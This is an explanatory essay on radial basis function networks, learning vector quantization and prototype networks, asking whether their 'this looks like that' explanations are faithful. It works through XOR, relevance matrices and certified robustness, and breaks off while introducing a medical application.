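# Radial basis, LVQ and prototype networks: are their explanations faithful?

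## Local units, concepts and faithful explanations

Some neural networks classify an input by measuring how close it lies to stored examples or typical cases. These include radial basis function (RBF) networks and learning vector quantization (LVQ), which both date from the 1980s, and the more recent prototype networks, which apply the same idea to the output of a deep image-recognition network. They are appealing because the comparison used to classify an input also seems to explain the result. Suppose a network finds that part of a photograph is close to the beak of a royal penguin in the training set, and labels the photograph "royal penguin". A designer can put the two patches side by side and caption them "this looks like that". Looking at the patches is not enough to tell whether the caption correctly describes the calculation behind the label.

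A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many small computing units, also called neurons. A unit usually computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) describe in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. Training adjusts the weights. The network receives a photograph as a long list of pixel values, and its later layers turn that list into one or more lists of other numbers. A list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the input into these new vectors, and the feature space, which many papers call the latent space, is the space they occupy. A good encoder places two photographs of the same penguin, taken a step apart, close together in feature space, even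 though they may differ at nearly every pixel.

### Two kinds of unit

The usual artificial neuron stores a vector of weights *w* and, leaving out a constant offset, computes

max(0, *w*·*x*)

where *w*·*x* is the dot product: multiply the matching entries of *w* and the input *x*, then add up the results. Call this a direction unit. A local unit also stores a vector, its centre, but computes

exp(−‖*x* − *w*‖²)

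where ‖*x* − *w*‖ is the ordinary distance between input and centre. Give both units the stored vector (1, 0) and they behave very differently.

| Input | Direction unit | Local unit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | about 10⁻³⁵ |
| (1, 5) | 1 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

The direction unit responds ten times as strongly to (10, 0) as to its own stored vector, and its output has no maximum. It also gives the same output for (1, 0), (1, 5) and every other point whose first coordinate is 1. For the local unit, points with equal output form a circle around the centre, and only the centre produces the maximum. Sapkota (2024) compares the two units in *Metric as Transform* and argues that this makes the local unit easier to interpret, because one can read its output as a similarity score.

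To find out what a direction unit stands for, researchers have to search for inputs that raise its output. Since the output has no finite peak, they also need a rule to keep those inputs from growing without limit. For an output that represents a class, the basic method Montavon and colleagues describe penalises inputs far from the origin. The resulting images are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour, and often look unnatural. A local unit needs no search, because its stored vector is the input that produces its highest output. The output falls steadily with distance from that vector, so "this unit detects things like this" seems to be just a description of the formula.

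The formula guarantees that a high output means a short distance in the space the unit works in. A reader can check that distance by eye in a two-dimensional drawing, but not in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions. A short distance in such a space also may not match what a person would call a resemblance.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) treats RBF units and direction units as different points on a trade-off between precision and recall. RBF units are precise but generalise poorly, because even a modest transformation of the input can move it away from the centre. Direction units catch many relevant inputs because they respond to everything in a certain direction, but they also respond too strongly in unfamiliar situations. The difference also affects whole networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions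 far away from the training data*, proved that as almost any input to a network of direction units is scaled up, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%. The theorem needs a mild condition that ordinary training almost always meets. In an RBF network, confidence far from the training data evens out across the classes.

"Local" has two meanings in this literature, which *An Adaptive Locally Connected Neuron Model* (Tek, 2018) distinguishes. Some units are local in their wiring because they receive only part of the input, such as one corner of an image. An RBF unit is local in the values it responds to, which requires it to receive every input. Here "local unit" always has the second meaning.

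### Local and distributed codes

The choice between a local and a distributed representation is separate from the choice between the two types of unit, so a layer of local units can use either representation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, define a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

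Suppose a set of on-off units has to record the position of a dot on a plane, and each unit switches on when the dot falls inside that unit's circular zone. With small zones that do not overlap, each unit stands for one position, which is a local code. With large overlapping zones, the dot switches on many units at once, and only the combination gives its position. The large zones locate the dot more accurately. For a feature with *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *n r*^(*k*−1), where *n* is the number of units and *r* the radius of the zones, so in six dimensions doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 32. The scheme fails when many dots are crowded together. Although each unit in such a layer has a definite centre, showing a user that centre, or the centres of the three most active units, would leave out most of what the layer has recorded.

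Ordinary trained networks seem to use distributed codes a good deal. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more patterns than it has units ends up with units that respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested how this affects human understanding. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments. In each trial, a participant looked at nine images that strongly activated either a single neuron or a learned direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons that an algorithm had extracted from the layer. The participant then chose which of two new images shared the pattern, so guessing would score 50%. The second experiment used the image network ResNet50 and matched the contrasting images by subject, because in the first experiment people could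 sometimes succeed just by ruling out an image with a different subject, such as a monkey. Participants in the second experiment chose correctly 85.1% of the time for learned directions and 76.2% for single neurons.

The gap is real but moderate, and single neurons still did far better than chance. The study used direction units, so it did not test how recognisable the centres of local units are. It does show that a code spread over many units can still contain patterns that people recognise, if someone looks along the right directions. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of neural networks, similarly argues that people can understand a distributed code made of independent features through those features, even when the number of possible combinations is enormous.

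### Concepts, plausibility and faithfulness

Here, a concept is a part or property that people can recognise across examples and describe in words, such as "striped" or "hooked beak". This is close to the default definition in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a survey by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), which notes that definitions vary. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says that a precise definition is difficult and lists desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own and resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter for predicting the class. Only the last of these is about prediction rather than human perception, so a stored vector can easily have one of the properties and lack the rest. Lee and colleagues describe how a concept can be tied to a single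 unit inside a network, to a direction or to the centre of a cluster. They place prototype networks among the methods that learn to encode concepts as vectors. Training finds those vectors without concept labels, so it is an open question in each case whether a person would recognise anything in them.

Of the two main standards for explanations, one likewise concerns people and the other concerns the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a network might sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous using only blue pixels, because all the poisonous specimens in its training pictures lay on a blue tray. An explanation that outlines the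 ring on the stalk and shows a death cap with the same ring would be plausible to a mycologist but unfaithful, because the ring had no effect on the output. An explanation that outlines a strip of blue along the bottom edge would be faithful, but it probably wouldn't convince the mycologist.

For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg don't want tests of faithfulness to involve any human judgement. They are equally wary of tests of whether an explanation helps people do their job. They imagine a system that, as explanations, highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

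Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a faithful explanation describes the model, which may not work the way the world does. The blue-tray explanation correctly describes the network but is useless as a guide to toxins. It is still preferable to an unfaithful one because it exposes the network's fault.

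### By construction or by measurement

An explanation is faithful by construction when its accuracy follows from how the network works. If a network multiplies a similarity score of 0.9 by a weight of 2 and adds the resulting 1.8 to a class score, then "this comparison contributed 1.8" is true by arithmetic. Rudin's claim in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that interpretable models supply explanations faithful to what they compute rests on this idea. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) applies it to prototypes, arguing that prototypes built into a model reflect its behaviour exactly, except for what is lost when a second network reconstructs a viewable example from the stored vector.

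The guarantee covers only the numbers that the network used, not people's interpretations of them. Neither "beak" nor the yellow box that a designer draws around part of a photograph is a quantity in the network. Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that someone still has to verify. They cite attention weights, which set how much each word in a text counts in a language model's calculation. Some researchers regarded these weights as explanations in their own right until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

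The alternative is to measure faithfulness. A common test is erasure, which removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important to see whether the decision changes, then removes the parts it marks as unimportant to see whether the decision stays the same. Painting the blue tray grey would show that the mushroom network relies on the tray's colour. Another test treats the explanation as a small model and counts how often it reaches the same decisions as the original. Such agreement is limited evidence, because two models can reach the same decisions using different factors. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that relied on race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would explain them by a factor that the original never used.

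Measurements of faithfulness can also disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight measures in a common form and argues that "faithfulness" does not fully specify the relation between model and explanation, so each measure has to fill in the missing details. In an erasure test, for example, someone must choose what replaces the tray, and grey, black and a blurred copy of the background may give three different results. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be found, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. That seems the sensible way to use the word, provided that whoever uses it also names the test.

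### The chain behind "this looks like that"

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives a small example with two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin. An encoder turns a photograph into feature vectors, one for each region. The network scores each of these against each prototype, which is a vector taken from a training image. The prototype for a royal penguin's beak matches strongly in the bottom right of the photograph. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype. A final layer multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them into a total for each class, and the network predicts the class with the larger total. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, describes the same sequence in ProtoPNet, which made the approach popular.

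The explanation that reaches the user depends on all of these steps and two more: turning the match into a picture and looking at that picture.

| Link | What happens | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The photograph enters as pixel values | Differences that no viewer notices, such as compression, change the scores |
| Encoder | Layers turn pixels into a feature vector for each region | The vector for one region carries information from another |
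| Comparison | The network scores how close each vector lies to each prototype | Patches that score as close look unlike to a person |
| Picture | Software marks the matching region on the photograph | The marked pixels did not produce the score |
| Summation | The final layer weights the scores and adds them up | Comparisons that the user never sees decided the outcome |
| Reader | A person works out what the two patches have in common | The person credits shape when the match came from colour |

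A break in any one link can make the explanation misleading. Faithfulness by construction covers the comparison and the summation, where the explanation can use the network's own numbers. It doesn't establish which pixels influence a feature vector or how a reader will interpret a yellow box, so those links need experiments. The design does give people a place to look for faults. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) grants that an inherently interpretable model may still reason unfaithfully, but argues that its transparent computations let people identify the spurious steps and how they arose.

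## Radial basis function networks: units centred in the input space

The original radial basis function networks have no encoder. Their centres lie in the input space, so a centre for a 28-by-28-pixel image is a list of 784 brightness values that can be displayed as an image. The network only compares the input with its centres and sums the results, so if local units can serve as explanations in any network, they should do so in this one.

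### The network of 1988

Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, treated learning as curve fitting. A network has to pass a smooth surface through or near the known examples, and its answer for a new input is the height of the surface at that point. Each hidden unit *j* has a centre *c*ⱼ, and the network's output is

λ₀ + Σⱼ λⱼ φ(‖*x* − *c*ⱼ‖)

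where φ is some function of distance, the λⱼ are output weights and λ₀ is a constant. The usual φ is the Gaussian, which makes each unit compute exp(−‖*x* − *c*‖²/2σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the output falls: it is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one width away, 0.14 at two widths and 0.01 at three.

With a centre on every training example, the network can reproduce every training answer exactly, including any errors. *Radial Basis Function Networks* (Lowe, 2015) illustrates this with 20 noisy samples from a sine wave. Twenty centres give a curve that passes through every noisy sample, three give almost a straight line, and seven come close to the original wave. With fewer centres than examples, the output weights can only be chosen to minimise the total squared error. Once the centres and widths are fixed, the output is linear in the weights, so linear algebra gives the best weights directly.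 Other networks of the time had to improve their weights in small steps and could get stuck at a poor solution.

Besides the Gaussian, Broomhead and Lowe used the multiquadric, √(*c*² + *r*²), where *r* is the distance from the centre and *c* is a constant. This function is lowest at the centre and grows without limit as *r* increases. Lowe later wrote that people often wrongly assume the units to be local and Gaussian, and that the Gaussian can be a bad choice numerically. An RBF network has local units only if its designer picks a function that falls with distance. Most claims about interpretability concern networks with local units. By 1991, Wettschereck and Dietterich already counted the ability to interpret the centres as "prototypes" among the Gaussian network's attractions.

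### Training in two stages

Broomhead and Lowe spread the centres evenly or picked them from the training examples. Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, used the data to position them. They considered learning everything from the labelled answers at once, but abandoned this for a two-stage method that needed less computation.

The first stage does not use the labels. The *k*-means algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each training input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the centres settle. The spacing of the centres then determines the widths of the units. In the version that the machine-learning researcher John Platt describes, a unit's width is set by the distance to the nearest other centre. The second stage uses the labels to fit the output weights by least squares.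 Moody and Darken instead used a step-by-step rule that approaches the same solution. Training is fast partly because only a few units respond to any input.

A centre's appearance depends on how training placed it. A *k*-means centre is an average, so the centre for a cluster of handwritten sevens may be a blur that matches none of them. Some later methods add a third stage that adjusts centres, widths and output weights together to reduce the error, after which a centre need not be typical of the data. Sapkota found that, with small pictures of clothing, centres that started as training images still looked like clothes when training moved them slowly but developed artefacts when it moved them faster.

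### A worked example

The classic small test is exclusive-or (XOR). It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No straight line separates the two classes. Broomhead and Lowe solved the problem with centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, sets the same problem as an exercise with 2σ² = 1, so that each unit computes exp(−distance²).

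| Input | Unit at (0, 0) | Unit at (1, 1) | Sum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.14 | 1 | 1.14 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1 |

By symmetry the two output weights are equal, which leaves two equations: λ₀ + 1.135λ = 0 and λ₀ + 0.736λ = 1. Solving them gives λ = −2.50 and λ₀ = 2.84. The output, 2.84 minus 2.50 times the sum, is therefore 0 for inputs that match and 1 for inputs that differ. Broomhead and Lowe found that without the constant λ₀, the best-fitting weights are positive and give matching inputs the higher output.

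Broomhead and Lowe chose these two centres by hand to exploit the symmetry of the problem. Clustering would have missed them, because it places centres according to where the inputs are, which need not be where the targets change. With two clusters, *k*-means pairs neighbouring corners of the square and puts the centres at the midpoints of opposite sides, say (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). The inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) are then the same distance from each centre, so each unit responds identically to both. The network therefore gives them the same output whatever its output weights, although their targets differ. With four clusters, there is a centre on each corner and this problem disappears.

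### Regions and rules

A Gaussian unit's output is at least *a* exactly when the input lies within σ√(2 ln(1/*a*)) of the unit's centre. In the XOR network, the output of the unit centred at (0, 0) is above 0.5 inside a circle of radius 0.83, so the input (0, 1), at distance 1, falls outside.

One can also read the unit as an if-then rule. With two inputs, the Gaussian splits into a product:

exp(−‖*x* − *c*‖²/2σ²) = exp(−(*x*₁ − *c*₁)²/2σ²) × exp(−(*x*₂ − *c*₂)²/2σ²)

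The first factor measures how true "*x*₁ is about *c*₁" is, the second does the same for *x*₂, and their product measures how true both are together. The output weight gives the conclusion, so the first XOR unit becomes "if *x*₁ is about 0 and *x*₂ is about 0, subtract 2.50".

Engineers were already writing such rules by hand for fuzzy inference systems, which control machines using graded statements like "if the room is cool and the air is damp, heat gently". Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that the two systems compute the same function under certain restrictions. The network must have one unit for each rule, and each rule's conclusion must be a constant. The grades within a rule must be Gaussians of equal width, and "and" must mean multiplication. Both systems must compute their output in the same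 way, as either a weighted sum or a weighted average.

Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on 'functional equivalence between radial basis function networks'*, objected that this list is incomplete. Their counterexample is a very common design with two inputs and four rules, in which every graded statement appears in more than one rule. For instance, "*x*₁ is low" might appear in both the rule for "low and low" and the rule for "low and high". Units in an RBF network don't share statements this way. Each has its own centre, so if training moves only one of the two centres, "low" comes to mean two different things. Andersen and colleagues proposed revised restrictions that cover many more fuzzy systems.

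For explanation, the useful step is to convert the network into fuzzy rules. Steele and Godjevac describe a way to do this in *Radial Basis Function Artificial Neural Networks and Fuzzy Logic*, along with an application in robotics. As long as the rules keep their membership grades, they are the network written in another notation, so they are faithful by construction. However, the output layer adds up every rule, so the rule that best fits an input may not decide the answer.

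Replacing the grades with plain intervals, such as "*x*₁ between −0.83 and 0.83, and *x*₂ between −0.83 and 0.83", misdescribes the unit's region as a square when it is a circle. At the corners of the square each factor is 0.5, so the unit's output is 0.25. With *n* inputs the output at a corner is 0.5ⁿ, which for 784 pixels is about 10⁻²³⁶, effectively zero. A rule with 784 conditions is also too long for anyone to read, so rules of this kind suit problems with only a few measured inputs.

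### Far from every centre

Suppose the XOR network receives the input (10, 10). The two entries match, so the answer should be 0. But both hidden units output almost nothing, which leaves only the constant 2.84, and anyone who reads large outputs as "different" will get the wrong answer. The hidden units' low activity correctly indicates that the input is unlike anything stored, but the output alone does not show this.

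A classifier does better, because it has a natural way to express ignorance. It usually has one score for each class and turns the scores into confidences by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. When all the scores are near zero, all the classes get equal confidence. Hein and colleagues worked out how far away an input has to be for this to happen in an RBF network without constants. With *K* classes, every confidence lies within ε of 1/*K* if the squared distance to the nearest centre is at least

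2σ² · ln(α / ln(1 + *K*ε))

Here α measures how strongly the output weights favour one class over another. For each pair of classes, the differences between their weights are summed across all the centres, and α is the largest of these sums.

In a network with two classes, one centre per class, a width of 1, and an output weight of 5 from each centre to its own class, α is 10. At either centre, the confidence is 99.3% if the other centre is far away. Beyond about 3.5 widths from both centres, it must lie between 49% and 51%. If the output layer includes constants, as most do, the confidence far from both centres instead approaches a level set by those constants, which is 50% only when they are equal.

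Hein and colleagues described getting a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers one answer that doesn't use local units. It adds an extra class whose score overtakes all the others as the input moves away from the training data. A system can therefore lose confidence on strange inputs even if it can't identify a stored case that resembles an ordinary input.

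Sapkota applied a related idea to a network that compares distances to stored centres. An extra unit acts like a centre that is the same fixed distance from every input. If every real centre is farther away, the extra unit responds most strongly and the network rejects the input. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the network easily rejected random noise. After some tuning, it also rejected many adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause a wrong answer. If the fixed distance is too short, the network also rejects genuine pictures.

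Rejection worked best when the centres looked like training images. It worked better when the altered images could go up to ten times beyond the normal range of pixel values than when they had to stay within it. This is what one would expect from a test of distance, which catches inputs that are far from every centre, but an attacker can get past it by staying close to a centre of the wrong class.

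### The cost of many dimensions

Ten centres along each axis would make a reasonable grid for many problems. Such a grid needs 100 units for two inputs, 1,000 for three, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

Distances between random points also vary less, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. If two points are picked at random in a cube with sides of length 1, the squared difference between them along each axis averages 1/6, with a standard deviation of 0.197. Over *n* axes, the average squared distance grows in proportion to *n* but its standard deviation only to √*n*, so the standard deviation is 1.18/√*n* of the average. That is 84% in two dimensions and 4% in 784.

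Suppose a Gaussian unit's width is set so that a typical point gives an output of 0.37. In two dimensions, points whose squared distance is one standard deviation below or above the average give 0.85 and 0.16. In 784 dimensions they give 0.38 and 0.35, so the output barely differs from one random point to another. If the width is much narrower, the output is practically zero for nearly every random point.

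Sapkota restores the contrast by subtracting the smallest distance from every distance and dividing by their spread before taking the exponential. But the nearest centre then always scores 1, however far it is from the input, so a high score no longer means that the input resembles the centre.

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, argued that the deeper difficulty is how often the function to be learned goes up and down. A local unit describes only its own neighbourhood, so every bump needs its own unit and examples to place it. Along any straight line, a weighted sum of *k* Gaussians of equal width plus a constant can cross zero at most 2*k* times, so a class boundary that some line crosses 2*k* times needs at least *k* units.

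Their extreme case is parity, which extends XOR to *d* inputs: the task is to tell whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any single input reverses the answer. They proved that a network of equal-width Gaussian units, centred on the possible inputs, needs at least 2^(*d*−1) units to solve it. That is two for XOR, as in the worked example, and 524,288 for 20 inputs. A layer of *d* direction units is enough, because they can all respond to the number of ones and switch on at different counts.

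Real data are unlike parity and fill only a small part of the input space. Almost no setting of 784 pixels looks like a digit, and most small changes to a "3" leave it a "3". The centres therefore only have to cover the regions where inputs occur. How many are needed depends on the number of ways in which digits vary, which is far below 784.

In one experiment, Sapkota used randomly chosen training images as centres and their labels as output weights, with no training. These are the average accuracies on the test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and of Fashion-MNIST.

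| Stored images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 38% |
| 200 | 76% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 89% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 89% | 74% |

A thousand centres provide most of the accuracy, so the figure of 10⁷⁸⁴ doesn't indicate how many this problem needs. But the accuracy also stops rising as centres are added. A trained network with 500 direction units reached about 90% on Fashion-MNIST, and no number of stored images in the experiment came near that. Something other than coverage seems to limit the stored images, most likely the distance itself, since a digit moved a few pixels to the side can end up far from where it was in pixel space. The fixed rule for averaging the labels may also contribute.

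### Local units on top of an encoder

An encoder can help with both problems by reducing the number of dimensions and learning a space in which shifted copies stay close together. In *Radial Basis Function Networks for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Amirian and Schwenker (2022) put an RBF network on top of several standard encoders, all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Their final models turned each photograph into a vector of 8 to 64 numbers, which the RBF network compared with 20 to 100 centres.

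The RBF network needed two changes. The encoder keeps moving the feature vectors during training, which soon leaves the original cluster centres out of date, so the *k*-means error was added to the training objective. The Gaussian was also replaced with 1 − *r*²/σ², because distances are large at the start of training, so the usual functions give tiny outputs and the signal that should correct the encoder fades.

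The system offers two kinds of explanation. One shows the training images nearest to the input in feature space, and Amirian and Schwenker judged from examples that people can interpret these. The other shows the clusters that contributed most to the decision, with training images arranged around each centre. They called these pictures "not visually conclusive", because the clustering ignores the labels. This is unsurprising, since the network had 50 centres for 200 bird species.

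In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the clusters that Amirian and Schwenker chose to display had images of the same digit at about the same distance from the centre, forming rings around it. The output layer receives only the distances, so training had pushed each class towards a characteristic distance. A network like this can recognise a digit partly by its distance from a centre it doesn't resemble. This is possible because, in a space of *n* dimensions, the exact distances to *n* + 1 suitably placed centres determine a point's position. The result is a distributed code, so "this input is like that centre" is a poor summary of it.

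The new function also makes the second kind of explanation harder to read. It still peaks at the centre, but it falls below zero at distance σ and keeps falling without limit. A centre very far from the input can therefore have a large negative output, which a negative output weight turns into a large positive contribution. A cluster could then be listed as the main reason for a decision because the image is unlike it. Far from all the centres, the class scores no longer fade to zero, so confidence is no longer spread evenly across the classes.

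Hryniowski and Wong (2019) ran into the same conflict between locality and training in *DeepLABNet*, which replaces the fixed nonlinear function in a deep network with a small RBF network that acts on one number at a time. They compared three choices of φ on three image datasets, and the Gaussian came last or tied for last on each, by small margins. They attribute this to its output vanishing away from the centre, the same property that makes a local unit easy to interpret. The centres in *DeepLABNet* are single numbers, so there is nothing to show a user in any case.

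Ullah and Zia (2025), in *Hybrid Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, kept the Gaussian and used a pretrained encoder without changing it. Their system divides each skin lesion image into four segments and encodes each one separately. Users pick informative segments from the training images, and *k*-medoids clustering selects 15 of them per class as prototypes. The network scores each segment of a new image against these prototypes and averages the resulting decisions over the image.

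This design avoids two of the faults in the chain. A *k*-medoids centre is always an actual example, so the doctor sees the stored case itself rather than a blur. Because the encoder handles each segment separately, the vector for one segment cannot carry information from another. But the explanation names only the most active prototype, while the class score adds up all of them.

Both systems were less accurate than the best ordinary networks they were compared with. Amirian and Schwenker's was 29 percentage points behind on birds, and Ullah and Zia's was 10 points behind on one of the two skin datasets. Both papers give examples of their explanations, but neither tests whether removing a cluster or covering a segment changes the decision, or what users understand from the pictures.

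## Learning vector quantization: classifying by the nearest prototype

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1988, stores prototypes, each with a class label, and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. Unlike an RBF network, it has no output layer, so distant prototypes cannot outweigh the nearest. The original version also has no encoder, so "this looks like that" fully describes its decision rule.

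### Moving the prototypes

Training starts with one or more prototypes per class, placed, for example, at the average of the class's training examples. The algorithm takes the training inputs one at a time and finds the prototype nearest to each. It then moves that prototype a small fraction of the distance between them, towards the input if their labels match and away from it if they differ.

Suppose the nearest prototype is at (2, 2), the input is (3, 4) and the fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.1. The input lies (1, 2) away from the prototype, so the step is (0.1, 0.2). The prototype moves to (2.1, 2.2) if it belongs to the input's class and to (1.9, 1.8) if it does not.

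The prototypes divide the space into cells, one around each prototype, and all inputs in a cell get the same label. The boundary between two neighbouring cells runs midway between their prototypes. A later version of the method, LVQ2.1, concentrates on these boundaries. When an input falls near the boundary between a prototype of its own class and one of another class, the algorithm moves the first prototype towards the input and the second away from it.

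Under this rule the prototypes can drift apart indefinitely. Sato and Yamada traced the drift to the sizes of the two steps in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (1995). Each step is proportional to the distance between the input and the prototype being moved. An input is usually closer to the prototype of its own class, so the push is stronger than the pull. If the input is at distance 1 from its own class's prototype and 2 from the other, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a pull of 0.1 and a push of 0.2.

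Their generalized version derives both steps from a cost based on

μ = (*d*⁺ − *d*⁻) / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻)

where *d*⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and *d*⁻ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The value lies between −1 and 1, and is negative when the classification is correct. For the input (3, 4), with the correct prototype at (2, 2) and a wrong one at (6, 5), the squared distances are 5 and 10, so μ is −0.33. If the wrong prototype were at (4, 4), its squared distance would be 1, and μ would be +0.67, an error. Reducing this cost reverses the balance of the two steps: at distances of 1 and 2, the pull is now twice as strong as the push.

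Sato and Yamada tested the method on 500 printed Chinese characters in 13 fonts, with one prototype per character. Of the 6,500 test images, class averages used as prototypes without further training misclassified 0.23% (about 15 images), LVQ2.1 misclassified 0.11% (about 7) and the generalized version 0.05% (about 3). μ also shows which decisions are close. Refusing to classify any image with μ of −0.02 or more would have removed the remaining mistakes while rejecting about five images.

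### Learning the distance

Ordinary distance gives every measurement the same importance. Schneider, Biehl and Hammer (2009), in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, let training adjust the distance along with the prototypes. The squared distance between an input *x* and a prototype *w* becomes

(*x* − *w*)ᵀ Λ (*x* − *w*)

where Λ is a square table of learned numbers called the relevance matrix. With two measurements that differ from the prototype's by *a* and *b*, this is λ₁₁*a*² + λ₂₂*b*² + 2λ₁₂*ab*. The algorithm actually learns another matrix, Ω, and computes Λ as ΩᵀΩ, which guarantees that no squared distance is negative. It usually also scales the diagonal entries, λ₁₁ and λ₂₂ here, to add up to 1. Each can then be read as one measurement's share of the total relevance.

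The other entries apply to pairs of measurements. Suppose λ₁₁ and λ₂₂ are both 0.5 and λ₁₂ is −0.4. An input that differs from the prototype by (1, 2) has a squared distance of 0.9, while one that differs by (1, −2) has a squared distance of 4.1. A matrix like this suits measurements that normally rise and fall together, such as height and weight, because it treats a person who is both taller and heavier than the prototype as fairly similar to it.

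Changing the relevances can change the decision even if the prototypes stay where they are. In the earlier example, the input is (3, 4) and the prototypes are at (2, 2) and (6, 5). If λ₁₂ is zero and the relevances are 0.5 and 0.5, the squared distances are 2.5 and 5, so the first prototype is nearer. With relevances of 0.1 and 0.9, they are 3.7 and 1.8, so the second is nearer. An explanation that shows only the winning prototype therefore leaves out part of the reason for the decision. In another variant, each prototype has its own matrix, so a measurement can matter for one class but not for another.

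### What a user can check

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why LVQ is interpretable. The prototypes lie in the input space or map easily onto it, people can understand the distance formula, and the classification rule is simple. A user can inspect the prototypes, the formula and the rule, and redo the calculation.

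The calculation also shows how much each measurement contributed. In the example with equal relevances, the wrong prototype is farther away by 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The first measurement contributes (9 − 1)/2 = 4 to this difference and the second contributes (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The input is therefore assigned to the first class because its first measurement outweighs its second. This explanation is faithful by construction, but it requires both the nearest prototype and the nearest one from another class.

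Unlike an RBF classifier without constants, plain LVQ cannot express uncertainty about an input far from every prototype. In *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) describe drawing a sphere around each prototype and rejecting inputs that fall outside all the spheres, a remedy similar to Sapkota's.

Distances can also be used to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter the decision. If an input moves by a distance *r*, its distance to the nearest correct prototype grows by at most *r*, and its distance to any wrong prototype shrinks by at most *r*. The decision therefore cannot change while *r* is less than half the gap between the distances to the nearest correct and nearest wrong prototypes. For the input (3, 4), these distances are √5 ≈ 2.24 and √10 ≈ 3.16, so the certified radius (half the gap) is about 0.46.

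That bound is usually smaller than the true radius, because it allows for a change that moves the input directly away from one prototype and towards the other, which is usually impossible. The prototypes here are 5 apart, so the true radius, which is the distance to the midline, is (10 − 5)/(2 × 5) = 0.5. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, showed how to compute the exact radius efficiently when there are thousands of prototypes.

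For an existing LVQ model trained on handwritten digits, the simple bound certified 34.4% of the test images as both correctly classified and safe against any change of size 1.58, while the exact calculation certified 67.1%. A change of that size could alter every pixel by 5.6% of the range from black to white. However, the certificate covers only the distance measure it uses, and moving a digit slightly to one side can be a much larger change than 1.58.

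### Urine steroids and adrenal tumours

LVQ suits problems with a modest number of meaningful measurements, and one medical application, classifying adrenal lumps, has had an unusually large test. The adrenal glands sit above the kidneys and make steroid hormones. About 5% of body scans happen to reveal a lump in one of them. Most are harmless growths called adenomas, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which doctors can cure only by operating early. Doctors often cannot tell the two apart on scans, so many patients have unnecessary surgery.

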